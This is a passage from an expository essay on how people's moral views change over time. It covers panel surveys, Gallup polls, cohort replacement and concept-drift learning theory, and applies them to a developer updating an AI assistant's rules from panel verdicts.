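The two models predict a person's third answer differently. If people update, the second answer is the best predictor and the first adds nothing. If people are settled, both earlier answers are equally good evidence about the baseline, so their average is the best predictor. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated φ, the weight of the second answer relative to the first. It is 0.5 when the two are equally informative and approaches 1 when only the second matters. For the three rows of the table above, φ would be 0.50, 0.62 and 1.00.

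They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey included three panels, each interviewed three times about two years apart. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of the questions, about 40%. Most of the others showed a little updating, and more than half of all the estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

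A fairly high φ can represent very little updating. For one of the moral questions, whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape, the estimate was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 switched sides between the first two interviews. In the third, 147 kept the new answer and 110 went back to the old one. If all the switching had been noise, we would expect about 129 to keep the new answer, so Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, under 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

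This count is probably only half the true number. Noise should lead as many people to keep a new answer as to go back to their old one. Since 110 people went back, noise probably explains about 110 of those who kept their new answer. That leaves 37 people, or 1.6%, who changed lastingly, though chance could easily move the 37 up or down by 16. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, most questions show lasting change in less than 1% of people, and none show it in more than 5%. Even if those limits are doubled to 2% and 10%, lasting change is still much rarer than temporary change for most questions.

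The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating in years when President Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage and some leading Republicans followed. Kiley and Vaisey think the issue's unusual prominence led more people than usual to revise their views. But prominence can't be the whole explanation, because there was also updating on premarital sex and on whether children should obey adults or think for themselves, neither of which was in the news much.

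On some questions, what people were judging had changed. The highest φ was for confidence in the people running the executive branch. It was 0.95 in the panel that ran from 2008 to 2012, when a new president took office between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the panel from 2010 to 2014, when Obama was president throughout. People may have applied the same standards to a different administration.

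Of the 108 questions with some sign of updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference between younger and older adults, and on most of those, younger adults updated more. On whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, for example, all the evidence of updating came from people aged 30 or under. But on whether aging parents should live with their children, older people updated more, perhaps because the question had become practical for them.

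### The same survey with a stricter test

A method that predicts only the third answer gets almost no information from someone who gives the same answer twice and then a different one. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) instead fitted models to all the averages, variances and covariances across the three waves. They fitted two versions of settled dispositions and four of active updating, then compared the best of each on a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. They also analyzed the three panels separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel.

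Settled dispositions explained the answers better in 71% of these cases and active updating in 16%. The rest were inconclusive. Of the 176 questions that appeared in all three panels, 69 fit settled dispositions better every time. Only three fit active updating better every time, and they were not moral questions but asked about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because someone who buys a gun usually still has it at the next interview.

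This result differs from the earlier one, in which most questions showed at least some updating, partly because of sample size. Kiley and Vaisey had pooled the panels, so a few people who changed in any of them could make a question show updating. A single panel has fewer such people, and 58 questions favored settled dispositions in one panel and active updating in another. For some of these, circumstances probably differed between panels. For others, such as support for legal marijuana, Vaisey and Kiley suggest that lasting change may have been occurring throughout, but too rarely to be detected in every sample. The 71% is therefore the share of cases where the evidence did not justify adding lasting change to the model, which does not show that nobody changed.

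An even simpler model, in which each person has a fixed baseline and the population's average never moves, fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably and, by a stricter standard, 53% well. This is fairly reassuring for a developer who worries that last year's survey is already out of date, at least for questions as familiar as those in the General Social Survey.

This reassurance has limits. Each panel lasted only four years and included only adults, so it missed any changes in people's views before age 18. Neither method can properly estimate how many people are changing, since a few large changes and many small ones can give similar results. Both methods also count a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move of equal size from "disagree" to "agree", although only the second is a reversal.

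### What longer panels add

Four years may be too short to see people change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used 428 measures of attitudes, values and the like from six long-running panel studies in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. Depending on the measure, people answered between 3 and 18 times over 3 to 36 years. Lersch modeled each person's answers as temporary variation around their own straight line, so one person could move slowly up the scale while another moved down or stayed the same.

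In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) report that this model of gradual change did best on 297 of the 428 measures. Settled dispositions did best on 112, active updating did best on none, and the other 19 were inconclusive. Lersch concluded that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life.

The changes were small, so they count less against the idea of settled dispositions than they may seem to. On average, people moved about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If the eulogy panel's views have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, that would be about a tenth of a point in a decade, while the noise in a single answer might typically be a whole point. The average could still hide a few people who changed a great deal.

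Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, argue that the two sides disagreed mainly because they were asking whether people change at all. With enough years and enough people, the answer is nearly always yes. For example, confidence in the press and in religious leaders both showed updating in the 2020 analysis, but lasting change matters more than three times as much for the press.

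To measure how much people's views changed lastingly, the researchers pooled the data from both sides, 609 questions in all, and divided the variation in answers into three parts. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55 to 70% of the variation, temporary fluctuation and measurement error for 22 to 37%, and lasting change within people for only 3 to 8%. When temporary fluctuation and measurement error were excluded, the median share for lasting change was 9%, and the highest for any question was 26%. Questions about gender roles and civil liberties had some of the lowest shares.

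These shares depend on how long a study runs. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last interview, the share attributed to lasting change usually fell, so the studies disagreed partly because they ran for different lengths of time. The straight-line model also suits slow drift better than a sudden shift, which it would fit partly as a slope and partly as noise. The longer data are still consistent with the main finding from the shorter panels, that lasting change in adults is common, usually small, and easy to confuse with the much larger temporary variation.

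### Re-polling the same panel

Kiley and Vaisey warn against drawing any conclusion about lasting attitude change from two waves of a survey. A developer who re-interviews a panel after a year should therefore presume that an individual's new answer is temporary. The developer needs to keep each person's answers, not only the averages, and ask at least a third time.

The abortion question suggests a simple way to estimate roughly how many people changed their answer lastingly. Among those who switched sides between the first two surveys, the estimate is the number who kept their new answer in the third minus the number who went back. If 140 people in a panel of 1,000 switch, and 85 then keep the new answer while 55 go back, the estimate is 30 people. Chance typically produces a difference of about 12, so this is decent evidence of drift. In a panel of 100 with 14 switches, chance typically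 produces a difference of nearly four, so a developer couldn't reliably detect lasting change in fewer than seven or eight members on a single case.

Replacing each person's old answer with the latest one makes sense for a developer if people are changing their minds, but it discards good evidence if their views are settled. If a person's view is fixed and each answer is typically off by one point at random, averaging three answers reduces the typical error to 0.58 points. For most questions in the General Social Survey, people's answers from four years earlier predicted their current answers about as well as those from two years earlier.

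Verdicts on AI may well be among the exceptions, though. All of these data predate ChatGPT. People had decades to settle their views on abortion or free speech, but not on whether software should mention what it found in a dead man's email. Some will have no settled view to return to, and others may form one during the study. The thing they are judging also keeps changing. "An AI assistant" in this year's survey may be a much more capable system than it was in last year's, just as "the executive branch" meant a different administration after 2008. A developer can reduce this problem by describing in each case exactly what the assistant can do and what it knows. If the verdicts still change, the cause is more likely to be a change in people's standards.

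Asking people the same question repeatedly can change their answers, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. People may form a firm view because someone keeps asking them for one, or repeat an old answer to seem consistent. Kiley and Vaisey doubt that this explains their results, because people were too inconsistent to have been trying to repeat their earlier answers, and because it is hard to see why the effect would appear only on certain questions. But their respondents had two years to forget each interview. A panel that sees the eulogy case every three months will remember it, so the developer should also put the case to some new people each time and compare their answers with the panel's.

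In two panels with more than 22,000 people in total, Dias found no compelling evidence that opinions that fit a person's basic values last substantially longer than those that don't. Opinions that matched the position of a person's political party usually lasted, even when they conflicted with the person's values, while opinions that fit the values but not the party were relatively unstable. So people whose answers stay the same may not have thought harder about them. These opinions were about public policy, and the finding may not apply to questions on which parties have no position, such as those about eulogies. But if an AI question became partisan, giving more weight to the steadiest panel members could mean favoring the most loyal partisans.

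A panel can become a poor guide to the public even if its members' views never change, because its members age and nobody who comes of age after the developer recruits them joins. If most adults' views are as settled as these surveys suggest, much of the change in a population's views must come from cohort replacement, as younger generations replace older ones. A developer who only re-polls the same people will miss that change.

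## Polls of whole populations over decades

Polls that draw a new random sample each time include people who have recently come of age, but they can't show which individuals changed their answers.

Every May since 2001, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans whether they consider certain behaviors morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether they should be legal. The list now has 20 behaviors. According to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, acceptance of most of them rose over two decades and has recently leveled off or fallen, though usually not to its starting level. The full results from Gallup (2026) show this pattern for two of the moral questions and one legal question.

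| % of US adults | 2001 | 2007 | 2012 | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations are acceptable | 40 | 47 | 54 | 63 | 69 | 71 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 62 |
| The law should recognize same-sex marriage | – | 46 | 50 | 64 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 69 | 68 | 65 |
| Changing one's gender is acceptable | – | – | – | – | 46 | – | 43 | 44 | 40 | 38 |

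In May 2026, acceptance of five behaviors was six to nine points lower than a year earlier: birth control (83%), having a baby outside marriage (58%), gambling (57%), sex between teenagers (35%) and cloning animals (27%). Acceptance of six behaviors was at a record low: birth control, gambling, cloning animals, changing one's gender, medical testing on animals and the death penalty. Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to accept the death penalty and somewhat more likely to accept animal testing, so this isn't simply a turn to the right.

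### How large a one-year change has to be

Gallup interviewed 1,001 people in 2026 but asked only about 750 of them each moral question. It reports a margin of error of ±4 points for the whole sample and ±5 for each moral question. These margins are wider than those for simple random samples of the same sizes because Gallup weights its answers to match the population, which adds noise.

The difference between two polls includes the noise in both, as with two answers from one person. If each poll has a margin of error of *M*, the margin for the difference is √2 × *M*. With 20 questions, we would expect about one to exceed its margin by chance in a year when opinion hasn't changed. To keep the chance of a false alarm on any of the 20 at 5%, the threshold for each question has to be high enough that chance alone would exceed it only once in 400 times (0.05/20).

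| Each year's sample | Change needed on one question | Change needed with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, textbook margin | 4.4 points | 6.8 points |
| 1,000 people, Gallup's margin of ±4 | 5.7 points | 8.7 points |
| 750 people, Gallup's margin of ±5 | 7.1 points | 10.9 points |

These thresholds apply when a question splits people evenly and both polls are equally precise. They are lower when most people agree. For birth control, they are about 5 points for one question and 7.5 points for 20 questions.

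Gallup calls all five falls significant. According to the last row of the table, a six-point fall in acceptance of gambling could easily be due to chance, while a nine-point fall probably wouldn't be if gambling were the only question. After adjusting for all 20 questions, only the fall for birth control could still be significant.

The falls are more convincing together than individually. If opinion hadn't changed, about one behavior in 20 would have dropped by six points or more. Five or more behaviors would have done so in about one year in 500, provided the questions were independent. But the same 1,001 people answered every question, so the results aren't independent. Gallup adjusts its sample for age, education, party and several other characteristics, but doesn't list religion among them. A sample that happened to include too many devout people could lower the measured acceptance of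 birth control, teenage sex and babies outside marriage all at once.

The changes within each party are harder to interpret. Acceptance of divorce, for example, fell by 14 points among independents and rose by 12 among Republicans. If each group made up a third of the 750 people, a one-year change would need to be about 12 points to exceed sampling error. With three groups and 20 behaviors, about three of the 60 comparisons would show a change that large by chance.

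Several years of data are more informative than one. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations averaged 67.3% from 2019 to 2022 and 63.5% from 2023 to 2026. This 3.8-point drop is slightly larger than the difference of up to about 3.4 points that chance would usually produce between two four-year averages. Support for same-sex marriage, which Gallup asks its full sample about, also fell by six points between 2023 and 2026. Downey's *Sexual morality*, which analyzes the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2024, finds that opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 points in the 30 years after 1990, then rose a little after 2020. The recent decline in acceptance is therefore probably real, though small compared with the earlier rise in acceptance.

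Changes in method can also look like changes in opinion. In May 2004, Gallup asked about same-sex marriage after other questions about gay rights, and 42% of respondents said that the law should recognize it. In four polls between February and July of that year that didn't ask those questions first, 32% to 36% said so. Some wording also differed, and opinion may have moved a little between polls, but question order probably explains much of the gap. A developer who adds a few questions before the eulogy case could produce a shift of similar size even if no one's view had changed.

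### Separating new generations from changed minds

Researchers can estimate how much of a change comes from cohort replacement and how much from adults changing their views by comparing the answers of people born in the same years across repeated polls. Different people born in the 1950s may have answered in 1990 and 2010, but both groups are samples of the same generation.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, did this with 39,772 answers to the General Social Survey. The share of Americans who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller used a method that the sociologist Glen Firebaugh described in 1989, which fits a straight-line equation:

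acceptance = *a* + *b* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Here *b* is how much acceptance rises per year among people born at the same time, and *c* is how much it rises from one birth year to the next within the same survey. Change within cohorts contributes *b* times the number of years between the first and last surveys, and cohort replacement contributes *c* times the increase in respondents' average birth year.

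| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points | +3.5 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 | about +17 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 | about +27 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 | about +47 |

The two contributions don't add up exactly to the actual change because opinion didn't move in a straight line.

In the first period, the average hardly moved for 18 years because two changes canceled out. More accepting generations were replacing less accepting ones, while people within each generation were becoming less accepting. A developer who tracked only the average would have concluded that nothing was changing. After 1991, people within each generation became more accepting, and this shifted the average more than the replacement of generations did.

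The method can't fully separate the causes. A person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, so if people become less accepting as they grow older, the equation splits that effect between its two terms, and the results don't show this. Cohort replacement also includes other differences between generations. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for education, religious attendance, political views and several other characteristics, its estimated contribution fell by 46% for the full period and by 60 to 70% for each shorter period.

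It is unusual for adults to change their minds as much as they did about same-sex relations. *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018* (Hout, 2020) covers 276 questions. For 69% of them, differences between cohorts were larger than differences between survey years. Premarital sex is an example. Downey reports that the share of Americans who considered it always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to about 20% in 2024. More than 70% of people born in 1900 held this view, compared with close to 10% of those born in the 2000s. After Downey adjusted for the differences between cohorts, the share varied by only about eight points over the half-century, and it rose between 1980 and 2000.

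Hout finds that cohort differences were also the larger factor for same-sex relations. This finding and Kranjac and Wagmiller's can both hold because they measure different things. Hout measures how well birth year and survey year account for differences among everyone interviewed since the 1970s, whose birth years span about a century. Kranjac and Wagmiller measure how far each process moved the average. Generations can differ greatly while the average moves slowly, because only a small share of the adult population is replaced each year.

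Some evidence comes from outside the United States. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* covers 56 questions from the World Values Survey in eight countries, including Argentina, Japan, South Africa and Sweden, between 1981 and 2020. Most answers changed little. Views on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed the most consistently. The replacement of older cohorts by younger ones usually explained more of that change than shifts within cohorts, although in Sweden the two were about equal. The researchers also asked 802 people how hard it would be for most people in their country to discuss each question. Change on the harder topics tended to come more from cohort replacement, perhaps because people rarely hear arguments on subjects that others avoid, but the effect was small.

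### The speed limit on cohort replacement

Suppose 2% of adults die each year and the same number of young people come of age. If acceptance is 30 points higher among the young people than among those who die, this replacement raises the average by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points a year. The 2% is slightly high, since an adult life of 60 years implies about 1.7%. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's three periods, replacement contributed about 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points a year.

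When opinion shifts much faster than generational replacement can explain, people must be changing their minds. Gallup's figure for gay or lesbian relations rose by 31 points in the 21 years to 2022, or 1.5 points a year. Replacement, at 0.6 points a year, would account for only about 13 of those points. Support for legalizing marijuana changed even faster. According to Hout, it fell between 1972 and 1990, recovered, and then rose from 36% to 65% between 2006 and 2018, or 2.4 points a year. Replacing 2% of adults annually could not have moved the average that fast, even if everyone who died had opposed legalization and everyone who came of age had supported it.

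The recent falls can't come from replacement either, because younger adults are still more accepting. In 2026, 81% of Americans aged 18 to 34 accepted gay or lesbian relations, compared with 48% of those aged 55 and over. For changing one's gender, the figures were 57% and 24%. If these gaps reflect generations rather than age, replacement should have raised acceptance of changing one's gender by about three points between 2021 and 2026. It fell by eight points, so people who were already adults must have lowered it by about 11 by changing their views, minus any part of the fall that is sampling error.

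People who have changed their minds can change them back within a few years, as the history of opinion on marijuana and same-sex relations suggests. Change is harder to reverse when it comes from younger generations replacing older ones, because a generation with different views has to come of age, and the average then moves back just as slowly. Vaisey and Kiley point out that this slowness can keep a culture's views stable even while the information around people is changing.

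Generational replacement is also hard to detect in polls. At 0.6 points a year, two polls with Gallup's margin of ±5 would have to be about 12 years apart before the change exceeded sampling error. With annual polls, a fitted straight line would show the change after about ten polls. A developer who surveys the public every year therefore has no reason to rush a revision to keep up with a new generation. If the average jumps by five points in a year, the cause is sampling error, a change in method, or adults who changed their answers, and another survey would help to show which.

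It is less clear why so many adults changed their minds about same-sex relations. Kranjac and Wagmiller discuss three possible causes: campaigners and the media increasingly presented the issue as one of civil rights, more people knew someone who was openly gay, and the law changed. They don't claim to have separated the effects of these causes. An effect of the legal change would matter for a revision loop because it would mean that a rule can change people's verdicts on it. Earlier research they cite found that residents of states that legalized same-sex marriage were much more likely to become more accepting than less accepting. Other research found a backlash in some places where the federal government imposed legalization after local legislation had failed.

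The national trend doesn't show whether the Supreme Court's 2015 decision requiring every state to allow same-sex marriage changed people's views. Acceptance rose from 49.3% in 2014 to 58.3% in 2018, but that is 2.3 points a year, only a little faster than the average of 1.9 since 2004. If the decision had an effect, it mostly continued a change that was already under way.

### Cycles within the year and between elections

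Some changes in a population's moral views may repeat each year. Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller (2024), in *Do moral values change with the seasons?*, analyzed 232,975 questionnaires that Americans completed between 2011 and 2020. People endorsed loyalty, authority and purity most strongly in spring and autumn, and least strongly in midsummer and midwinter. Psychologists call these three values "binding" because they help hold groups together. Support for care and fairness showed no consistent seasonal pattern. Hohm and colleagues found similar cycles in binding values in Canada and Australia but not in the United Kingdom. In the American data, the cycle partly followed a similar one in anxiety.

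A later study by Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller, *Seasonal cycles in basic human values* (2026), partly supports this. They combined 13 years of answers from 31,981 Americans into a single typical year and looked for cycles in ten broader values. Four had cycles that were consistent across years: conformity, achievement, power and benevolence. Conformity, the closest of these to the binding values, peaked in February and March and again, less strongly, in August and September.

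The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Bazaz and colleagues report that the seasonal curve for conformity explained 17% of the variation between weekly averages. But they tested the curve on the same 52 averages they had fitted it to, and a curve that can have two unequal peaks would explain about 8% of the variation in random data. People also chose when to fill in the online questionnaire, so different kinds of people may have responded at different times of year. Hohm and colleagues still found their cycle after controlling for age, sex, income, religiosity and politics, so differences in who responded are less likely to explain the cycle in the binding values.

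The cycles may be real, but Bazaz and colleagues say their effects on individuals are small. A developer can easily guard against them by surveying in the same month each year. Gallup always asks its moral questions in May, so an ordinary seasonal cycle can't explain the falls in 2026. Comparing a March survey with a July one would be riskier, especially for cases about obedience, loyalty or decency.

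Elections produce a much larger cycle in people's judgments of the country as a whole. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low* reports that 97% of Republicans in 2023, under President Biden, said the nation's moral values were getting worse. That share fell to 39% in 2025, after President Trump returned to office, and rose to 67% in 2026. The share of Democrats who rated those values as poor was 28% in 2024 and rose above the Republican share in 2025. Answers to a question about whether AI is making society worse might swing in the same way. People have less reason to think about who is president when they are asked what an assistant should tell a particular man about his brother.

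General pessimism might still affect specific judgments. In the May 2026 poll that recorded the five falls in acceptance, a record 56% of Americans rated the country's moral values as poor, up 12 points. An unusually gloomy month or sample could have lowered both sets of answers. If so, some of the lost acceptance should return in later polls.

### Predicting the direction of change

If opinion moved in a predictable direction, a developer could anticipate it. Swedish researchers Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and Irina Vartanova have developed a theory that predicts this direction from the arguments people use. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) divides moral arguments into two types. "Individualizing" arguments appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, and "binding" arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. The theory assumes that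 moral liberals respond only to individualizing arguments, while moral conservatives respond to both types. The position with more individualizing arguments on its side has what the researchers call an argument advantage, and the theory predicts that it will gradually spread.

For example, suppose half of liberals and half of conservatives hold the advantaged position. In a given year, 10% of each group hears someone argue for a position and is open to changing their minds. Half of these people hold the disadvantaged position, and half of the arguments they hear are for the other side, so 2.5% of each group switches to the advantaged position. Another 2.5% of conservatives switch the other way, so the split among conservatives stays the same. Liberals find the arguments for the disadvantaged position less convincing. If this makes them 40% less likely to switch to it, only 1.5% do, and the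 advantaged position gains one percentage point among liberals. The next year, everyone hears slightly more arguments for the advantaged position, so support also starts to grow among conservatives.

The researchers measure the advantage by asking people which arguments could support each side of a question, whatever their own view. They score the individualizing arguments for one side and subtract the score for the other, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Americans' and Greeks' answers produced almost identical scores across 32 issues.

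Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, registered their theory's forecasts for the General Social Survey before its next results came out. They correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% of the 60 opinions they could check in 2021, while extending past trends was right for 60%. Their forecasts of the size of the change had a typical error of 5.4 points, only slightly better than the 5.7 points from predicting no change. The pandemic had forced the survey to move from personal interviews to the web, and its response rate had dropped from 60% to 17%, so some of the apparent change in opinion may have come from the change in method.

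The largest error was on free speech for people who advocate military rule. The forecasts also missed by more than average on free speech for racists, the treatment of African Americans and police violence. The researchers suggest that the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol shifted opinion on these four subjects. Neither event explains the second-largest error, which was on spanking. Excluding the 14 opinions on the four subjects raises the success rate to 76%, but the researchers decided to exclude them only after seeing the results.

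The theory does better over longer periods. When the researchers applied it to data up to 2010 to predict opinion in 2018, its typical error was 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for predicting no change. This was a less demanding test, because they measured the arguments after most of the change had happened. People may learn better arguments for a position once it becomes popular.

The 2025 study tested the theory on 33 issues in 94 societies, although no society had data on every issue. The correlation between argument advantage and the average global change was 0.63. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest. The odds that a person accepted it nearly doubled every ten years. Traditional gender roles had a large disadvantage and lost support. The theory failed most clearly on giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, which had an advantage of 0.47 but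 lost support. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration changed people's concerns, which the theory doesn't allow for because it treats the arguments as fixed.

The recent American reversals are a harder test of the theory, which gives a strong advantage to accepting homosexuality (0.57) and to accepting a woman who chooses to be a single parent (0.43). Gallup has found falling acceptance of gay or lesbian relations since 2022 and of having a baby outside marriage since 2025. At the average global pace, acceptance of gay or lesbian relations would have risen from 67% of Americans in 2018 to about 77% by 2026, but Gallup found 62%. The questions differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but the gap is far larger than sampling error. The record low in acceptance of the death penalty fits better, since the theory predicts a decline and the researchers have found one in both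 the United States and Britain.

Strimling and colleagues could reasonably reply that their theory is about long-term trends, and that events can outweigh arguments for a few years. But then a short reversal can't refute the theory, and the theory can't be used to predict when a reversal will come or how long it will last. Their 2022 paper includes forecasts for 102 opinions up to 2030. If acceptance of same-sex relations is still below its 2022 level by then, the reply will be much less convincing.

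A developer could measure the argument advantage for a new case, since this requires no past polls. In the eulogy case, people who think the assistant should speak up might appeal to fairness, or to the man's freedom to decide what to say about his brother. Those who want it to keep quiet might say that it shouldn't cause him emotional suffering. Both sides have individualizing arguments, so the advantage might be close to zero, in which case the theory would give the developer no reason to expect opinion to drift either way.

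## Learning theory for a target that drifts

When a developer can't predict which way opinion will move, the rule can only follow verdicts that people have already given. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the early 1990s for uses such as detecting spam, forecasting financial trends and analyzing consumer preferences. They call it concept drift, which *A survey on concept drift adaptation* describes as change over time in the relation between input data and the target a system must predict. In a revision loop, the input is a case, and the target is the verdict most people would give now, or the share of people who would give it. Researchers call this target the correct label, but here it is correct only as a prediction of what people will say.

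### New cases and new verdicts

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines drift more broadly, as any change in the combination of cases and labels. This includes virtual drift, a change in which cases arrive, and real drift, a change in the right label for a given case.

Suppose a developer samples real requests each year and asks a panel whether the assistant should keep quiet about a painful fact. Panelists favor silence 70% of the time when the user has no decision that depends on the fact, but only 20% of the time when the user does. If four in five requests involve no such decision, panelists favor silence 60% of the time overall. If people start using assistants for weightier matters and half the requests involve such a decision, that figure drops to 45%, although nobody judges any case differently.

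Discarding old verdicts under virtual drift would be a mistake, because they are still correct for the cases they describe. Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts*, warn for much the same reason that strategies for real drift may not be the best ones for virtual drift. A developer can tell the two apart by asking the panel to judge some of the same cases every year. Usage logs also show changes in the mix of requests at little cost. Real drift is more expensive to detect because it typically takes labeled data, which here means paying people for verdicts.

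Sometimes the new cases are unlike any earlier ones, which *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls expansionary virtual drift. One example would be an assistant that can talk to the grieving man in his dead brother's voice. The old verdicts may all still hold, but they give little guidance on whether the assistant should mention the quarrel in that voice. New cases can also change how people judge the old ones, and then both types of drift happen at once.

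### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Researchers also classify drift by how it unfolds. In sudden drift, a new pattern of labels replaces the old one all at once. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), two distinct patterns coexist during gradual drift, while in incremental drift a single pattern changes smoothly. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns.

Cohort replacement is gradual drift in this sense, since two generations with different views coexist while their shares of the population change. Drift is incremental when adults each change their views a little every year. On the eulogy panel's seven-point scale, gradual drift replaces 3s with 6s, while incremental drift turns 3s into 4s and then 5s. The average can rise at the same speed in both cases, so a developer who keeps only averages can't tell which is happening. This matters because a rule based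 on the average of 4.5 halfway through gradual drift may suit neither generation.

A scandal or a new capability could cause sudden drift. The seasonal cycle in how much people value loyalty, authority and purity is the clearest candidate for recurring drift.

### How far back to look

The simplest way to follow drift is a sliding window. The developer chooses a length of time, averages the verdicts within it, and drops older ones at each revision. A longer window makes the average less noisy because it contains more verdicts, but also more out of date.

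Suppose support for keeping quiet is near 50% and rises by 2 percentage points a year, which is between the long-run rates for acceptance of gay relations and support for legal marijuana in the United States. The developer collects *n* verdicts a year, spread evenly, from different people. A single yes-or-no verdict then has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the average over a window of *T* years has a typical noise of 50/√(*nT*) points. The average verdict in the window is half a window old, so the window's average lags by 2 × *T*/2 = *T* points. The two errors combine as squares:

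(typical error)² = 50²/(*nT*) + *T*²

| Window | Lag | Noise, 100 verdicts a year | Total error | Noise, 10,000 verdicts a year | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1 points | 17.3 points | 17.3 points | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2.3 years | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
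| 10 years | 10.0 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

With 100 verdicts a year, the best window is about 2.3 years and the typical error is 4 points. With 10,000 a year, the best window is six months and the typical error is 0.9 points. The extra verdicts help little unless the developer also shortens the window. A developer who kept a five-year window with 10,000 verdicts a year would do barely better than one with 100, because nearly all of the error would come from lag.

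Even with the best window, a hundred times as many verdicts cut the error by a factor of only 4.6, compared with ten for a fixed target. Halving the error takes eight times as many verdicts instead of four, because the window also has to be shortened to reduce the error from drift. More data can always reduce the error further, but any finite number of verdicts leaves some, since averaging out noise requires using verdicts from when opinion was slightly different.

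The best window also depends on the speed of drift, which the developer doesn't know. If cohort replacement were the only source of change, support would drift by 0.6 points a year. With 100 verdicts a year, the best window would then be 5.2 years and the error would be 2.7 points. Guessing the drift wrong increases the error less than we might expect. Using the 5.2-year window while support was rising by 2 points a year would give an error of 5.6 points instead of 4. Using the 2.3-year window when the drift was 0.6 points a year would give an error of 3.4 points instead of 2.7.

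Discounting replaces the sharp edge of the window with a gradual fade. After each verdict, the developer updates a running estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × new verdict

The weight α sets how far each new verdict moves the estimate. With each new verdict, every older one loses a fraction α of its influence. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) applies this method to a classifier that tracks how common a class is. In its analysis, noise grows with √α and lag grows with drift/α, which is the same trade-off as for the window. In the example with 100 verdicts a year, the best α is just under 0.9%, which again gives an error of 4 points. A year-old verdict then counts about 42% as much as a new one.

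Windows and discounting differ more after a sudden shift. One year after the shift, the discounted average would have covered 58% of the distance to the new level, and the 2.3-year window 43%. After 2.3 years, the window would have covered all of it, and the discounted average 87%. Either method is adequate for slow moral change, such as a new generation replacing an old one.

### How small the error can be

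The worked example concerns one question, but a rule has to get many cases right, and learning theory has bounds for that harder problem. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) began this line of work and introduced the problem through Rip van Winkle. Each time he wakes, someone describes a possible action, he guesses whether it is appropriate in the present world, and he learns the answer before going back to sleep. The question is how long he can nap before his guesses become unreliable.

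Whether AI rules can keep up depends on how fast moral judgments change and how complex the rules are. Let Δ be the drift, the probability that a random case's label changes between one example and the next. Let *d* be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the rules, the size of the largest set of cases that they can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible combination. Rules with a single cutoff, such as "keep quiet if the fact would hurt more than this", have *d* = 1, because no cutoff can require silence about the less hurtful of two facts but not the more hurtful one. Rules that compare kidney patients by a weighted sum of five features have *d* = 5.

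Helmbold and Long analyzed a method that uses only the most recent examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. They showed that, for two common classes of rule, no method can keep its error below a constant times √(*d*Δ), and that their method comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

They assumed that the mix of cases stays fixed and that Rip always hears the true answer. Under these assumptions, using *w* recent examples leaves an error of about *d*/*w* from limited data, plus about *w*Δ from drift. The two are equal when *w* = √(*d*/Δ), which gives an error of about √(*d*Δ). *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) let both the mix of cases and the target change slowly. Its algorithm is also within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

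Human verdicts are noisy, though. If the noise can take any form, the error from limited data falls more slowly as verdicts accumulate, and the bound becomes:

error ≲ √(*d*/*w*) + *w*Δ

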